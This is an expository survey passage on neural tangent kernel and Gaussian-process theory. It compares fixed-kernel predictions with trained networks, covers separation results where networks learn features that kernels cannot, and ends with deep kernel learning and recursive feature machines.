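*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) changed one training choice at a time to see which ones break the match between kernels and trained networks. The main networks were either fully connected, with three layers of 2,048 units, or convolutional, with eight layers of 512 channels. With a small learning rate and no regularisation, the kernels beat the fully connected and flattened convolutional networks but did worse than the convolutional networks with pooling.

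Much of the fully connected networks' disadvantage came from random variation in initialisation, which the kernel prediction averages out. When the outputs of several trained networks were averaged, they performed as well as the kernel. Pooled convolutional networks already outperformed the kernel, and averaging increased their advantage, so it was not due to chance.

Ordinary training practices made networks differ more from the kernel prediction. Large learning rates moved the parameters away from the region where the linear approximation holds. Weight decay pulls parameters towards zero, whereas kernel ridge regression corresponds to pulling them towards their initial values. Combining weight decay with early stopping raised the accuracy of flattened convolutional networks by 10 to 15 points, which made them more accurate than the kernels.

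Lee and colleagues also trained linearised versions of their pooled networks. These versions follow the fixed-kernel equation at finite width. After more than 10 million steps, they still classified fewer than 90% of the training images and only about 70% of the test images correctly. Pooling makes the kernel's eigenvalues very uneven, so under the exponential law the components with small eigenvalues take an extremely long time to learn. The original networks did much better, which is hard to explain if their kernels stayed fixed.

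Better data preparation narrowed the gap by improving the kernels. Partly removing the correlations between pixels raised the pooled kernels' accuracy to about 83%, within 1 to 2 points of the networks. Adding shifted or mirrored copies of the images brought the pooled NTK to 83.7% and the pooled NNGP kernel to 84.8%. The NNGP kernel usually matched or beat the NTK, so training all the layers brings no general advantage if the kernel stays fixed.

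### More data

Computing the kernel for Lee and colleagues' pooled networks on CIFAR-10 took around 1,200 hours of GPU time. In 2023 Adlam and colleagues spread the work over many processors and used an iterative solver to apply infinite-width kernels to as many as five million examples (*Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*). They reached 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, then a record for a pure kernel method, by expanding the training set twentyfold with altered copies (augmentation). Standard convolutional networks trained with augmentation reach about 95%.

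A gap of a few points of accuracy between a network and a kernel at one sample size might come from details of training. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran therefore compared how errors fall as the dataset size n grows, in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022). In realistic image tasks, they found that networks' errors fell as a steeper power of n than those of the corresponding kernels, whether the kernels were computed at infinite width or from the finite network at initialisation. If a network's error fell as n^(−0.3) and the kernel's as n^(−0.2), the ratio of the kernel's error to the network's would double with every thousandfold increase in data.

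The difference in exponents is stronger evidence against the fixed-kernel account than any single accuracy comparison. A constant-factor difference could come from a poorly chosen penalty or finite-width noise, but in the learning-curve formula the exponent depends on the kernel's spectrum and the target. Vyas and colleagues also found that the finite networks' kernels kept changing through most of training, contrary to earlier suggestions that they settle after a few passes through the data.

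### Uncertainty and the Gaussian-process posterior

Good accuracy alone would not justify using a kernel's error bars for a network. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) tested three practical benefits that NTK theory seems to imply: faster optimisation, reliable uncertainty estimates and less forgetting when a network learns tasks in sequence. The benefits can appear in very wide synthetic networks, but the study found that the theory did not predict the behaviour of large architectures of practical width. Anyone using intervals from the NTK posterior therefore needs to check them on held-out data.

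Other evidence suggests that a Gaussian process can describe which functions training tends to find. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues studied the probability that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the network on small random batches of data, ends at a particular function. They compared it with the function's posterior probability, which is its probability when the network's parameters are drawn at random and only draws that fit the training data are kept. They estimated this posterior with a Gaussian process and identified each function by the labels it gives to a small set of test images. The two probabilities correlated strongly across many orders of magnitude, and both favoured functions with few errors.

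This supports the view that much of a network's bias toward good solutions is already present in its random initialisation. But a correlation over many orders of magnitude can hide errors that matter in practice. If SGD reaches one labelling 10% of the time and the posterior assigns it a probability of 1%, the two values still look close on a plot covering that range. Labels on a few images also provide little information about how the function behaves on other inputs or how confident the network is.

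Peleg and Hein (2024) later found a case in which the training algorithm matters. They compared SGD-trained networks with randomly sampled ones that also fitted small training sets perfectly. Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, and they attributed this to SGD rather than to the architecture. But greater depth hurt both kinds of network similarly, which fits the view that the initial distribution is responsible.

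### Fine-tuning a language model

Fixed-kernel predictions can work better when training starts from a network that has learned useful features. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2023), Malladi, Wettig and colleagues studied pretrained language models adapted to new tasks with small labelled datasets. They computed the tangent kernel at the pretrained parameters and extended the theory to Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step.

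Across 14 language tasks, fine-tuning often behaved as the kernel predicted when the task was phrased as filling in a missing word. For example, a film review might be followed by "It was" and a blank. This makes the new task resemble pretraining, so small parameter changes can be enough. The kernel here already contains what the model learned in pretraining, unlike the infinite-width kernel of a random network. The result therefore supports a local linear approximation for some kinds of fine-tuning, but it does not show that a kernel can explain how the model acquired its abilities.

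### How far kernels move: measurements from 2026

According to Huang and Deng, theorists have shifted their attention from fixed kernels towards networks whose representations change during training. Meanwhile, experiments have continued to show where the fixed-kernel description fails.

In *Kernel Reboot*, Mallak, Maalouf and colleagues (2026) compared NTK predictions with a trained network that takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour. The network had five hidden layers of 256 units and trained for 1,000 steps on a photograph of flowers. They measured quality in decibels, where 10 more decibels mean a tenfold smaller squared error. Given every pixel and run to convergence, the kernel reproduced the image almost perfectly, at 102 decibels. Limited to the equivalent of 1,000 steps, it reached only 18.9 decibels, while the network reached 32.1, a squared error about 20 times smaller.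 The network therefore learned fine detail much faster than the kernel calculation predicted, though the comparison used only one image.

When a circular region of the image was hidden, the converged kernel's squared error there was about half the network's (12.1 decibels against 9.0, where higher is better). But the kernel's picture was less realistic, because it filled the hole with a blur, while the network produced flower-like shapes, though in the wrong places.

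*Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, November 2026) reported how convolutional networks depart from the limit as depth and width grow together. The networks had 2 to 32 layers and 16 to 256 channels, and learned to tell aeroplanes from frogs using 2,048 CIFAR-10 images. The researchers measured how much the initial kernel varied between random initialisations and how much it "rotated" in training. Rotation is zero if all entries of the kernel matrix change by the same factor, and grows as their relative sizes change.

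Distinguishing changes in the kernel's size from rotation is useful because a change in size alone would not alter the final prediction. The centred networks in this experiment start with zero output, so rescaling the whole kernel would make them follow the same path at a different speed. In convolutional networks that were shallow relative to their width, the kernel changed substantially in size but rotated little. In fully connected networks of comparable width, it rotated even less.

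Rotation generally increased with the ratio of depth to channels, but the initial weight variance also mattered. With large weights, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and with small weights they shrink. At the boundary between the two cases, the variation in the initial kernel depended almost entirely on the ratio of depth to channels once both were large enough. Rotation during training followed the ratio less closely, and networks with the same ratio but different numbers of channels behaved differently.

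With small initial weights, the kernel was nearly the same for every random initialisation, yet it could still rotate considerably during training. At 256 channels, adding layers increased the rotation about tenfold but hardly changed the variation between initialisations. Deep networks of this kind are hard to train and may need more steps, which could contribute to the rotation. The experiment covered one family of networks and one two-class task, but it shows that low variation between initialisations does not guarantee a stable kernel during training.

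## What can trained networks learn that fixed kernels cannot?

A fixed-kernel model uses the same basis functions regardless of the labels, while training can align a network's hidden units with the few input directions the target depends on. For some targets, theorists have proved that this lets networks learn from far less data than fixed kernels need. The clearest proofs assume high-dimensional inputs with no preferred direction. Kernels do much better than they do in that setting when the inputs already vary most along the relevant directions.

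### A single neuron in high dimension

The simplest case is a target f₀(x) = g(w·x), a single neuron with an unknown unit vector w. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) considers inputs spread uniformly over a sphere of radius √d in d dimensions. It covers every rotationally invariant kernel, which on a sphere means every kernel that depends only on the inner product of its two inputs. These include the squared-exponential and Laplace kernels, and the NTK of a fully connected network of any depth with the usual Gaussian initial weights.

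Suppose n lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) for some whole number ℓ, and not too close to either end. Then every such kernel method learns essentially none of the part of f₀ above polynomial degree ℓ. Kernel ridge regression learns the part up to degree ℓ if the kernel's eigenvalues up to that degree are large enough, and any sufficiently small penalty gives the same error. Adding layers or tuning the penalty therefore doesn't remove the limit as long as the network stays in the fixed-kernel regime.

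The minimax rates given earlier are for fixed d and growing n, and their constants can be exponential in d. In this theorem, d and n grow together, and the result holds for each function, not only the worst one.

Gradient descent can do better if it trains a single neuron with the same activation g as the target. Ghorbani and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Mei, Bai and Montanari that, under technical conditions on g, the squared error is then of order (d log d)/n once n exceeds a constant times d log d. This setup gives the network a large advantage, since g is given and only the direction w is unknown.

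How much of the target a kernel fails to learn depends on the neuron. The next table gives the unlearned share of the target's variance when d is large, for a kernel with suitable eigenvalues. The S-shaped activation is 2Φ(u) − 1, where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function.

| Observations n | For d = 100 | S-shaped neuron | ReLU neuron | Cubic, u³ − 3u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d to d² | 100 to 10,000 | 4.5% | 27% | 100% |
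| d² to d³ | 10,000 to 1 million | 4.5% | 3.3% | 100% |
| d³ to d⁴ | 1 million to 100 million | 0.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The S-shaped neuron is mostly linear, so a kernel soon learns 95% of it and then makes almost no progress until n approaches d³. A kernel can therefore predict fairly accurately even when its error provably stays above zero. The pure cubic is the extreme case because it has almost no linear or quadratic part for the kernel to learn.

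### Why symmetry is expensive

The sphere in 100 dimensions has 171,600 independent cubic harmonics. A rotationally invariant kernel gives them all the same eigenvalue, so each gets at most 1/171,600 of the prior variance, including the only one that the target contains.

The counting argument used earlier for eigenfunctions also limits what a kernel machine can learn here. With n observations, its prediction lies in the span of n functions, so the shares of the 171,600 orthonormal cubic harmonics that lie in this span add up to at most n. The kernel and the input distribution are both rotationally symmetric, so every cubic harmonic has the same expected share, which is at most n/171,600. For 10,000 observations this is 5.8%, even if the labels contain no noise.

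The same count applies to finite-rank models whose random features favour no direction. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that with unlimited data, H random features can fit polynomials up to degree ℓ when H is between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1). The linearised network that trains only its hidden weights can fit polynomials one degree higher at the same width H, but it has Hd parameters instead of H, so the two models approximate equally well for a given number of parameters.

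Ghorbani and colleagues simulated this linearised network in 30 and 50 dimensions. The target was a sum of cubics, one for each coordinate, and the network did no better than a constant guess. They then pointed each hidden unit along a single coordinate axis and fitted only the output weights, which brought the error well below that of the constant guess. This model was still linear in fixed features, so the earlier failure came from choosing features without regard to the target.

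A network that adjusts its hidden weights can learn the right direction, but learning it can also be slow. In 100 dimensions, a random initial direction has an overlap t of about 1/√d = 0.1 with the true one. The correlation between two cubic neurons with overlap t is about t³, so its slope is about 3t², which is only 0.03 at the start. Averaging over n observations leaves noise of order 1/√n in the estimated slope, so detecting the slope takes on the order of d² observations, or 10,000. By this rough calculation, a pure cubic needs far more than d log d observations (about 460) but far fewer than the kernel's d³ (1 million).

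Fixed kernels also have difficulty with multi-index targets, which depend on the input through a small, fixed number of directions. If such a function is smooth, bounded and not a polynomial, a network with a constant number of hidden units can approximate it to any fixed accuracy, while the linearised models keep a positive error at any width polynomial in the input dimension d. In 2020 Ghorbani and colleagues knew of no general proof that gradient descent finds these networks, though they expected it to for some targets. Without such a proof, the comparison shows only what the models can represent, not what training achieves.

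### Parities and arbitrary features

The single-neuron theorem leaves open whether a kernel without rotational symmetry could do better. This question can be settled for a class of targets called parity functions. Let each input be a string of d bits with values +1 or −1, with all strings equally likely, and let the target be the product of an unknown subset of the bits. Any two different parities are uncorrelated, because at least one bit appears in only one of them and averages to zero.

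There are 161,700 three-bit parities on 100 bits. By the same counting argument, any m features chosen before seeing the labels capture on average at most m/161,700 of a three-bit parity, or 6.2% with 10,000 features. There are about 17 trillion ten-bit parities, so the share for those is negligible. The argument needs no symmetry in the features. With m = n it also covers kernels of infinite rank, because the span of the n kernel functions doesn't depend on the labels.

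The bound is an average over targets, though, so someone who knew the three bits could still use their product as the only feature and learn the function from one noise-free example. Without that knowledge, 25 noise-free labels would be enough for an exhaustive search through all the triples to find the right one with a probability above 99%.

*The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) gives a stronger result for the class of all parities. No feature map of polynomial size, with weights of polynomial size, can do even slightly better than guessing on every parity, although a ReLU network with one hidden layer of polynomial width can represent each of them.

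But being able to represent a function does not guarantee being able to learn it. Malach and colleagues consider statistical-query algorithms, which use only averages over the data distribution, each accurate to within a small tolerance. Most standard learning methods have statistical-query versions. No efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn the class of all parities, because an average that tests the wrong subset of bits gives no hint about the right one. For parities of a fixed number of bits, a kernel that includes every candidate product has polynomial size and can represent them all. Malach and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent finds such a parity with less data.

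They also proved that an efficient statistical-query algorithm can do better than guessing on a class of functions if and only if some polynomial-size kernel can. So if no polynomial-size kernel beats guessing on a class, no efficient statistical-query method does either, however deep the network it trains. Any advantage of training a network this way must therefore come from turning a slight improvement over guessing into an accurate prediction. The kernel may have to be designed for the class, so the result doesn't mean that a standard kernel will work.

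Some functions that deep networks can represent are hard for gradient descent as well. One example assigns alternating labels to 2^L narrow stripes along one input coordinate, where L is the number of layers (about a million stripes for 20 layers). A network with L layers can represent this function, but Malach and colleagues showed that the gradient is almost zero at a standard initialisation, so training barely starts. Their theorem assumes exact gradients, a smooth activation and a fixed input dimension. It does not cover stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time. Other researchers have shown that this method can imitate any efficient learning algorithm on a suitable network.

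### Four clusters

*Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures* (Refinetti, Goldt and colleagues, 2021) compares networks and kernels on a classification task. The inputs come from four Gaussian clusters whose centres form a square in two of the d dimensions, and clusters at opposite corners have the same label. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) pattern, which no straight line can separate. The other d − 2 coordinates contain only noise.

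When two classes form an XOR pattern in noisy d-dimensional data, a network with four ReLU units can come close to the best possible error with a number of observations proportional to d. Kernels and random features need a number proportional to d² to beat random guessing. The noise makes the inner products of different inputs so similar that the kernel is almost linear on the data, and a linear function cannot separate the XOR pattern. The product of two coordinates would separate it, but with d = 1,000 there are 499,500 such products, and the kernel gives them all equal weight.

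This difficulty disappears if the centres are far enough apart. With the centres at distance 1 from the origin and noise of standard deviation σ in each of the d coordinates, kernels start to work when the number of observations n reaches about σ⁴d², ignoring constants. For d = 1,000 and σ = 0.5, that is 62,500 observations. A classifier given the centres would still misclassify 14.5% of inputs.

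The constants can easily outweigh the better growth rate at realistic dimensions. In one network run with d = 1,000, the hidden weights were best aligned with the centres after about 300,000 observations (300d). The noise was low enough that the kernel formula gives a much smaller number of observations. The result therefore shows how the data requirements grow with d, but not which method needs less data at d = 1,000.

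Refinetti and colleagues derived differential equations for the network's training but did not attempt a rigorous proof, although they expect one is possible. They started the equations with the hidden weights already slightly aligned with the centres, which leaves out the initial search for that alignment. Extra hidden units made training more likely to reach a good solution but did not improve the final accuracy.

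### Targets built in layers

Depth can also help when the target is a composition of simple functions. *Backward Feature Correction* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) studies targets that compose L layers of quadratic functions, so the whole target is a polynomial of degree 2^L. With 100 inputs and three layers, the degree is 8, and such a polynomial can have about 350 billion monomials, compared with 5,151 for a single quadratic in 100 variables.

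A variant of stochastic gradient descent can provably learn such a target in time polynomial in d and 1/ε, where ε is the error. Any kernel method needs a number of observations or an amount of computation that grows like d raised to a power proportional to 2^L, even to reach a modest error. The lower bound also applies to regression on any features chosen in advance.

The network first learns a rough approximation of low degree, and the next layer then combines the resulting features into a polynomial of higher degree. One of their examples is

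x_1⁴ + 2x_2⁴ + 0.1(x_1⁴ + 2x_2⁴ + x_3²)²

Ideally, the lower layers would learn x_1⁴ + 2x_2⁴ and leave the rest to the layer above. When trained alone, they may instead learn something like (x_1² + 0.32x_3²)² + 2x_2⁴, because the x_3 term helps them approximate part of the last bracket. If all the layers train together, the upper layer gradually learns that bracket and removes it from the remaining error, so the lower layers can drop the x_3 term. Allen-Zhu and Li call this backward feature correction, and they consider it the paper's main contribution and the lower bound for kernels a side result.

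The theorem relies on restrictive assumptions, including that the trained network has quadratic activations and connections that skip layers, matching the form of the target. The target's layers must get rapidly narrower, and each must contribute much less than the one before. The number of layers can grow with d, but more slowly than log log d, which is only 2.6 when d is a million. The theorem proves that training a deep network can build features in stages, but not that networks for images or language do so.

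### When the inputs reveal the relevant directions

Kernels perform well on many image tasks, which seems at odds with these theorems. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, explain this with a model in which the inputs are not spread evenly. The target depends only on d_0 of the d input directions, and the inputs have variance r² in those directions and 1 in all others. Kernel ridge regression then behaves as if the input had an effective dimension of

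d_eff = max(d_0, d/r²)

and learning a polynomial of degree ℓ takes about d_eff^ℓ observations, up to a logarithm. (This is a different quantity from the effective dimension defined earlier, which counts basis functions.)

The formula follows because the kernel's degree-ℓ part is proportional to (x·x'/d)^ℓ, so multiplying the variance in the relevant directions by r² multiplies the corresponding eigenvalues by r^(2ℓ). The number of observations needed falls from d^ℓ to (d/r²)^ℓ. It cannot fall below about d_0^ℓ, because there are about that many linearly independent degree-ℓ functions of the relevant coordinates.

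The table applies the formula to d = 1,024 and d_0 = 16, the sizes in their simulations, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Variance ratio r² | Effective dimension | Observations for degree 2 | Observations for degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1 million | 1.1 billion |
| 8 | 128 | 16,000 | 2.1 million |
| 64 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |

At r² = 64, the kernel does as well as it would if the 16 relevant directions were known in advance. In the simulations, the networks had lower errors that depended less on r², though they still rose as r² fell. For networks, the paper proves only that a good approximation exists with a number of hidden units that doesn't depend on r², and the evidence that training finds one comes from the simulations.

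Photographs resemble the favourable case. Most of their variance is in broad patterns of light and dark, called low frequencies, which also largely determine what the picture shows. To test this explanation, Ghorbani and colleagues added high-frequency noise to Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small images of clothing, in both training and test images. Without the noise, the network and its kernels were about equally accurate. As the noise increased, the kernels' accuracy fell much faster than the network's.

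Another experiment replaced the low frequencies with random noise of matching variance, which forces a classifier to rely on fine detail. The kernels again lost more accuracy than the networks, including a convolutional kernel on CIFAR-10. A kernel's good performance on ordinary photographs is therefore weak evidence that it could replace a network on data where the informative directions have little variance.

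### Does the kernel limit explain anything?

The LessWrong forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* argues that kernel limits miss an essential part of deep learning. Because hidden units barely change during training in these limits, a unit that detects cars would have to exist at initialisation, which is extremely unlikely. The post still calls NTK/GP models "a great advance" and a good first step.

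In the comments, a critic objected that features might be combinations of many units. The post's author conceded that some combinations change noticeably even in the limit. Many small changes can add up when they are coordinated. But the tangent kernel stays fixed, so the theorems about fixed kernels still apply.

In transfer learning, a network trained on one task learns another more easily. In the kernel limit, training on the first task changes only the starting function for the second. Suppose a model has learned f₀ and the new task is −f₀. The kernel model starts with four times the squared error it would have starting from zero, and it must learn −f₀ with the same kernel. A network that has learned the relevant direction w only needs to reverse the sign of its output weight.

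Infinite width alone doesn't prevent feature learning. Hidden units change in the mean-field limit and in a limit for deep networks described in Microsoft's *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning*. In *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks*, Pleiss and Cunningham find that the kernels of deep Gaussian processes, which include neural networks as a special case, stop adapting to the data as width grows.

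The April 2026 LessWrong post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* rejects the NTK limit as an account of how networks learn, but credits the mean-field approach with predictions that experiments have confirmed. The post is wrong that only the last layer's weights change noticeably in the NTK limit, because the second term of the NTK comes from training the hidden units.

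A model without feature learning can still predict some of what networks do. Kernel theory correctly predicted learning curves for wide networks on simple tasks and the behaviour of some fine-tuned language models. According to the Kempner Institute's *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, linear models also reproduce many of the training phenomena seen in large language and vision models. The separation theorems are consistent with these results because they concern targets for which the initial features are inadequate.

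The theorems also don't establish why a particular network beats its kernel. The single-neuron result doesn't cover convolutional kernels, which are not rotationally invariant, and real inputs are rarely spread evenly in all directions. *Infinite Width Models That Work* (2024) attributes at least part of the NTK's weak performance to its reliance on simple optimisers such as SGD. The paper derives an infinite-width limit from Adam-like training dynamics, and in its experiments the resulting models closed the gap with finite networks. This is evidence that missing features don't explain every benchmark gap, but the limit for parities still holds because it applies to any model whose features are fixed before it sees the labels.

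## Can guarantees be given for features a network has learned?

Kernel theorems require features that do not depend on the labels used for the fit. A trained network meets this condition if it learns its features from one dataset and fits the weights that combine them on a separate dataset. Most training uses the same data for both, and the guarantees for that case are weaker or cover only simple models.

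### Refitting the last layer

Suppose we freeze every layer of a trained network except the last, and fit the last layer to a new task by ridge regression. The m units of the last hidden layer give each input x a vector of features φ(x), and the new output is a weighted sum of these features. At any width, this is exactly kernel ridge regression with the kernel φ(x)·φ(x'). The kernel has rank at most m, so the finite-rank bounds of Cheng and colleagues apply if the sample size n is large enough.

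For m = 768 (the width of the smallest GPT-2 language model), n = 10,000 new examples, noise variance σ² = 1 and a very small penalty, the squared error is about γ² + (σ² + γ²)m/n, where γ² is again the mean square of the component that the features miss. The label noise alone contributes σ²m/n ≈ 0.077.

| Missing component γ² | Squared error, n = 10,000 | Squared error, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
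| 0 | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The theorem gives no way to calculate γ². Features learned from photographs of animals may miss most of what matters in X-rays, yet the term σ²m/n would still be 0.077. Held-out examples don't isolate γ², because noisy labels and missing features both raise the held-out error. To separate the two, the engineer would have to measure the labels of some inputs more than once.

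Held-out data can still be used to bound the total error. If the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the average over 2,000 held-out examples within about 0.03 of the true average, with 95% probability. This bound applies to any model, but it can be computed only after the model is fitted, and it covers only inputs from the same distribution.

A Bayesian last layer is also overconfident in the same way as a truncated prior. With γ² = 0.5 and a weak prior, the average posterior variance is about 0.077, while the squared error is 0.62. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, a 95% interval contains the true function only about half the time.

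### When the labels shape the features

If the same labels train both the features and the last layer, the rank no longer measures how much noise the model can fit. In the extreme case, a network learns a single feature that equals the label y_i at every training input x_i. The kernel has rank one, so the formula gives a noise error of 1/10,000. But the model reproduces every label, including its noise, so its squared error against the true function at the training inputs is 1.

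In a milder version, the labels are pure noise and an analyst picks, from a million random features, the ten that correlate most strongly with them. At n = 10,000, ten features chosen in advance would add an error of 0.001. The selected ten add about 0.021, because their squared correlations with the noise are about 21 times larger than average.

The usual proofs average over the noise while holding the kernel matrix K fixed. They fail when the features depend on the labels, because K is then random and correlated with the noise. Splitting the data avoids this problem. If 5,000 examples train the features and the other 5,000 fit the last layer, the features don't depend on the second half's labels, so they can be treated as fixed and the finite-rank theorem applies. Fitting the last layer on half the data doubles the noise term to 0.154, and the features are also learned from half as much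 data.

Reusing the data can work well when there is little noise. Qadeer, Engel and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient kernel surrogates for neural network-based regression*, refitted trained networks with two kernels, the full tangent kernel and its last-layer part. Both usually improved on the original network, and the last-layer kernel did almost as well as the full one with far less computation. Their regression bounds compare the two kernels on smooth functions of one variable, measured without noise at evenly spaced points, so the bounds don't cover the danger of memorising noisy labels.

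### Deep kernel learning

Deep kernel learning combines a network with a Gaussian process. The network g maps each input to a few features, and a standard kernel compares those features, which gives the kernel k(g(x), g(x')). The user trains the network's weights by maximising the evidence, whose logarithm is, up to a constant,

−½ log det(K + σ²I) − ½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

The second term measures fit, and the first penalises kernels that could produce many different datasets. Early work expected this penalty to prevent overfitting.

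Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, found that deep kernel learning often overfits. On 200 points with one input variable, it produced a jagged curve that fitted worse between and beyond the data than an ordinary network trained on squared error.

They traced this to the kernel's overall scale s², which users nearly always fit too. If K + σ²I = s²A, the evidence is highest at s² = yᵀA⁻¹y/n, and the fit term then equals −n/2 for every network. In their example with 200 points, it settled near −100, as expected. Differences in evidence between trained models therefore come from the determinant, which a flexible network can reduce by making all the data points highly correlated.

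Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, objected that the best s² depends on the labels and on the rest of the kernel. Substituting it back leaves the quantity to minimise as

(n/2) log(yᵀA⁻¹y/n) + ½ log det A

so the fit still matters. A case with two observations confirms this. If the outputs are 1 and 2, there is no noise and both inputs have the same prior variance, the evidence is highest at a correlation of 0.8, not 1.

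The objection corrects the explanation of the overfitting, but Ober and colleagues did measure it. On CIFAR-10 photographs with batches of 500 images, they compared joint training of the network and the Gaussian process with freezing a pretrained network. The lower bound on the evidence was slightly higher with joint training, but the average log density on test images was worse, at −1.45 compared with −1.07 for the frozen network. With batches of 100, the two methods were about equal, which suggests that the randomness of small batches limits overfitting. Wilson and colleagues also accept that the evidence can be a poor guide to test performance, and list freezing a pretrained network among the remedies.

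Another remedy is to average over many plausible sets of weights instead of choosing one. Ober and colleagues did this by random sampling, which removed the jagged fit in the small example and improved the uncertainty estimates on images. The evidence is experimental and gives no bound on the error.

### Why the best-scoring kernel has rank one

In *Scalable Gaussian Processes with Low-Rank Deep Kernel Decomposition*, Zhu, Yuchi and Xie (2025) used a network to learn m basis functions φ(x) and defined the kernel as φ(x)·φ(x'). They proved that, for a fixed true function f₀ and known noise variance, the kernel f₀(x)f₀(x') has the highest expected log evidence. This kernel has rank one, however complicated f₀ is.

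The expected log density of a zero-mean Gaussian is highest when its covariance equals the average of yyᵀ, which here is f₀f₀ᵀ + σ²I. The kernel f₀f₀ᵀ would make prediction easy, because only one coefficient would be left to estimate, but building it requires knowing f₀. With only the labels, a flexible network can approach the kernel matrix yyᵀ instead. If the user also fits the noise variance, it can shrink towards zero, and the evidence then grows without limit and the width of the intervals goes to zero.

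To correct this, Zhu and colleagues add variance wherever the learned prior's variance is below its maximum, and penalise the total amount added. The table gives their results on a protein dataset with 32,011 training examples. Lower is better in both columns.

| Model | Root-mean-square error | Average negative log density |
|---|---|---|
| Standard kernel, 128 inducing points | 0.73 | 1.11 |
| 128 learned features, no correction | 0.73 | 4.34 |
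| 128 learned features, corrected | 0.65 | 2.28 |
| 1 learned feature, corrected | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| 128 learned features, corrected, small batches | 0.55 | 0.84 |

The correction roughly halved the negative log density, but the model with 128 features and exact training was still overconfident. It predicted more accurately than the standard kernel but had a worse log density. The single learned feature did better on both measures, so the rank of a learned kernel is a poor guide to how much it will overfit. Zhu and colleagues do not prove that the corrected intervals have the stated coverage.

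### The tangent kernel during and after training

If a network's tangent kernel settled early in training, kernel theory might describe the rest of training. Early measurements partly supported this. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers normally for a while, then switched to training only a linear approximation of the network. Waiting three or four epochs (passes through the data) before switching cut the linear model's error at least threefold. Waiting 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs was enough to match full training.

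In *Properties of the After Kernel*, Long (2021) used the tangent kernel from the end of training in a support vector machine, a standard kernel classifier. For some combinations of network and dataset, the classifier was much more accurate with this kernel than with the initial one, and most of the improvement came in the first few epochs. Long trained the network and the classifier on the same images, so the theorems for fixed kernels do not apply to the result, but its test accuracy is still a fair measurement.

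Vyas and colleagues found that the kernel keeps changing through most of training. They also froze the kernel of a network trained on 16,000 images and measured the power law by which its error fell as they fit it to more images.

| Model | Exponent | Error divided by, for ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 2.0 |
| Tangent kernel at initialisation | 0.185 | 1.5 |
| Tangent kernel frozen after 16,000 images | 0.103 | 1.3 |

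A learned kernel can therefore predict well at one sample size without explaining how the network improves with more data. Matching the network at each sample size required a kernel from a network trained on that many images. Fitting this kernel to the training images worked about as well as fitting it to fresh ones, so reusing labels did little harm on this task. The experiment used two classes of synthetic photographs, and noisier labels could give a different result.

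Later work also shows that the kernel keeps adapting. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) reports a network whose loss fell faster than predicted from the spectrum of its final kernel. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports that with larger learning rates, the kernel's leading eigenvectors lined up more closely with the labels, and that this happened while the curvature of the loss was falling. Earlier, Long found that larger learning rates produced better kernels, even at the same training error. Most proofs for fixed kernels assume small learning rates, so they don't cover the larger rates at which the kernel improves most.

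### Recursive feature machines

A recursive feature machine learns features without a neural network. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) introduced the algorithm, which repeats three steps:

1. Fit a kernel machine to the data.
2. Compute the gradient of its prediction with respect to the input at each data point, and average the products ∇f ∇fᵀ to get a d-by-d matrix M.
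3. Use M to measure distances between inputs in the kernel, and return to step 1.

If the prediction is 3x_1 + x_2 and there are 100 input coordinates, M has entries 9, 3, 3 and 1 for the first two coordinates and zeros elsewhere, so the next kernel ignores the other 98. The paper found that a similar matrix, computed from the gradients of a trained network with respect to a layer's input, closely matches the features the layer has learned. This finding is empirical and does not bound the network's error.

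Proofs exist for the linear case. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy (2024), in *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices*, showed that in this case the algorithm generalises iteratively reweighted least squares, an older method for finding sparse or low-rank solutions. Suppose the model has several outputs and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and least squares finds a real direction of strength 1 and a spurious one of strength 0.1. In the simplest version, each round multiplies these original strengths by s²/(s² + ρ), where s is the strength left by the previous round and ρ is the penalty. If ρ = 0.05 and s starts at 1 for both directions, then after three rounds the real direction has strength 0.95 and the spurious one 0.0005.

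*Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to noisy, finite samples. With high probability, the learned feature matrix stays within order √(d/n) of the one that infinite data would give, at every iteration, where d is the input dimension and n is the number of samples. For d = 768, that is 0.28 at n = 10,000 and 0.028 at n = 1,000,000, ignoring constants. A user can calculate this rate before training, but must assume that the true relationship is linear and low-rank and that the inputs vary equally in all directions.

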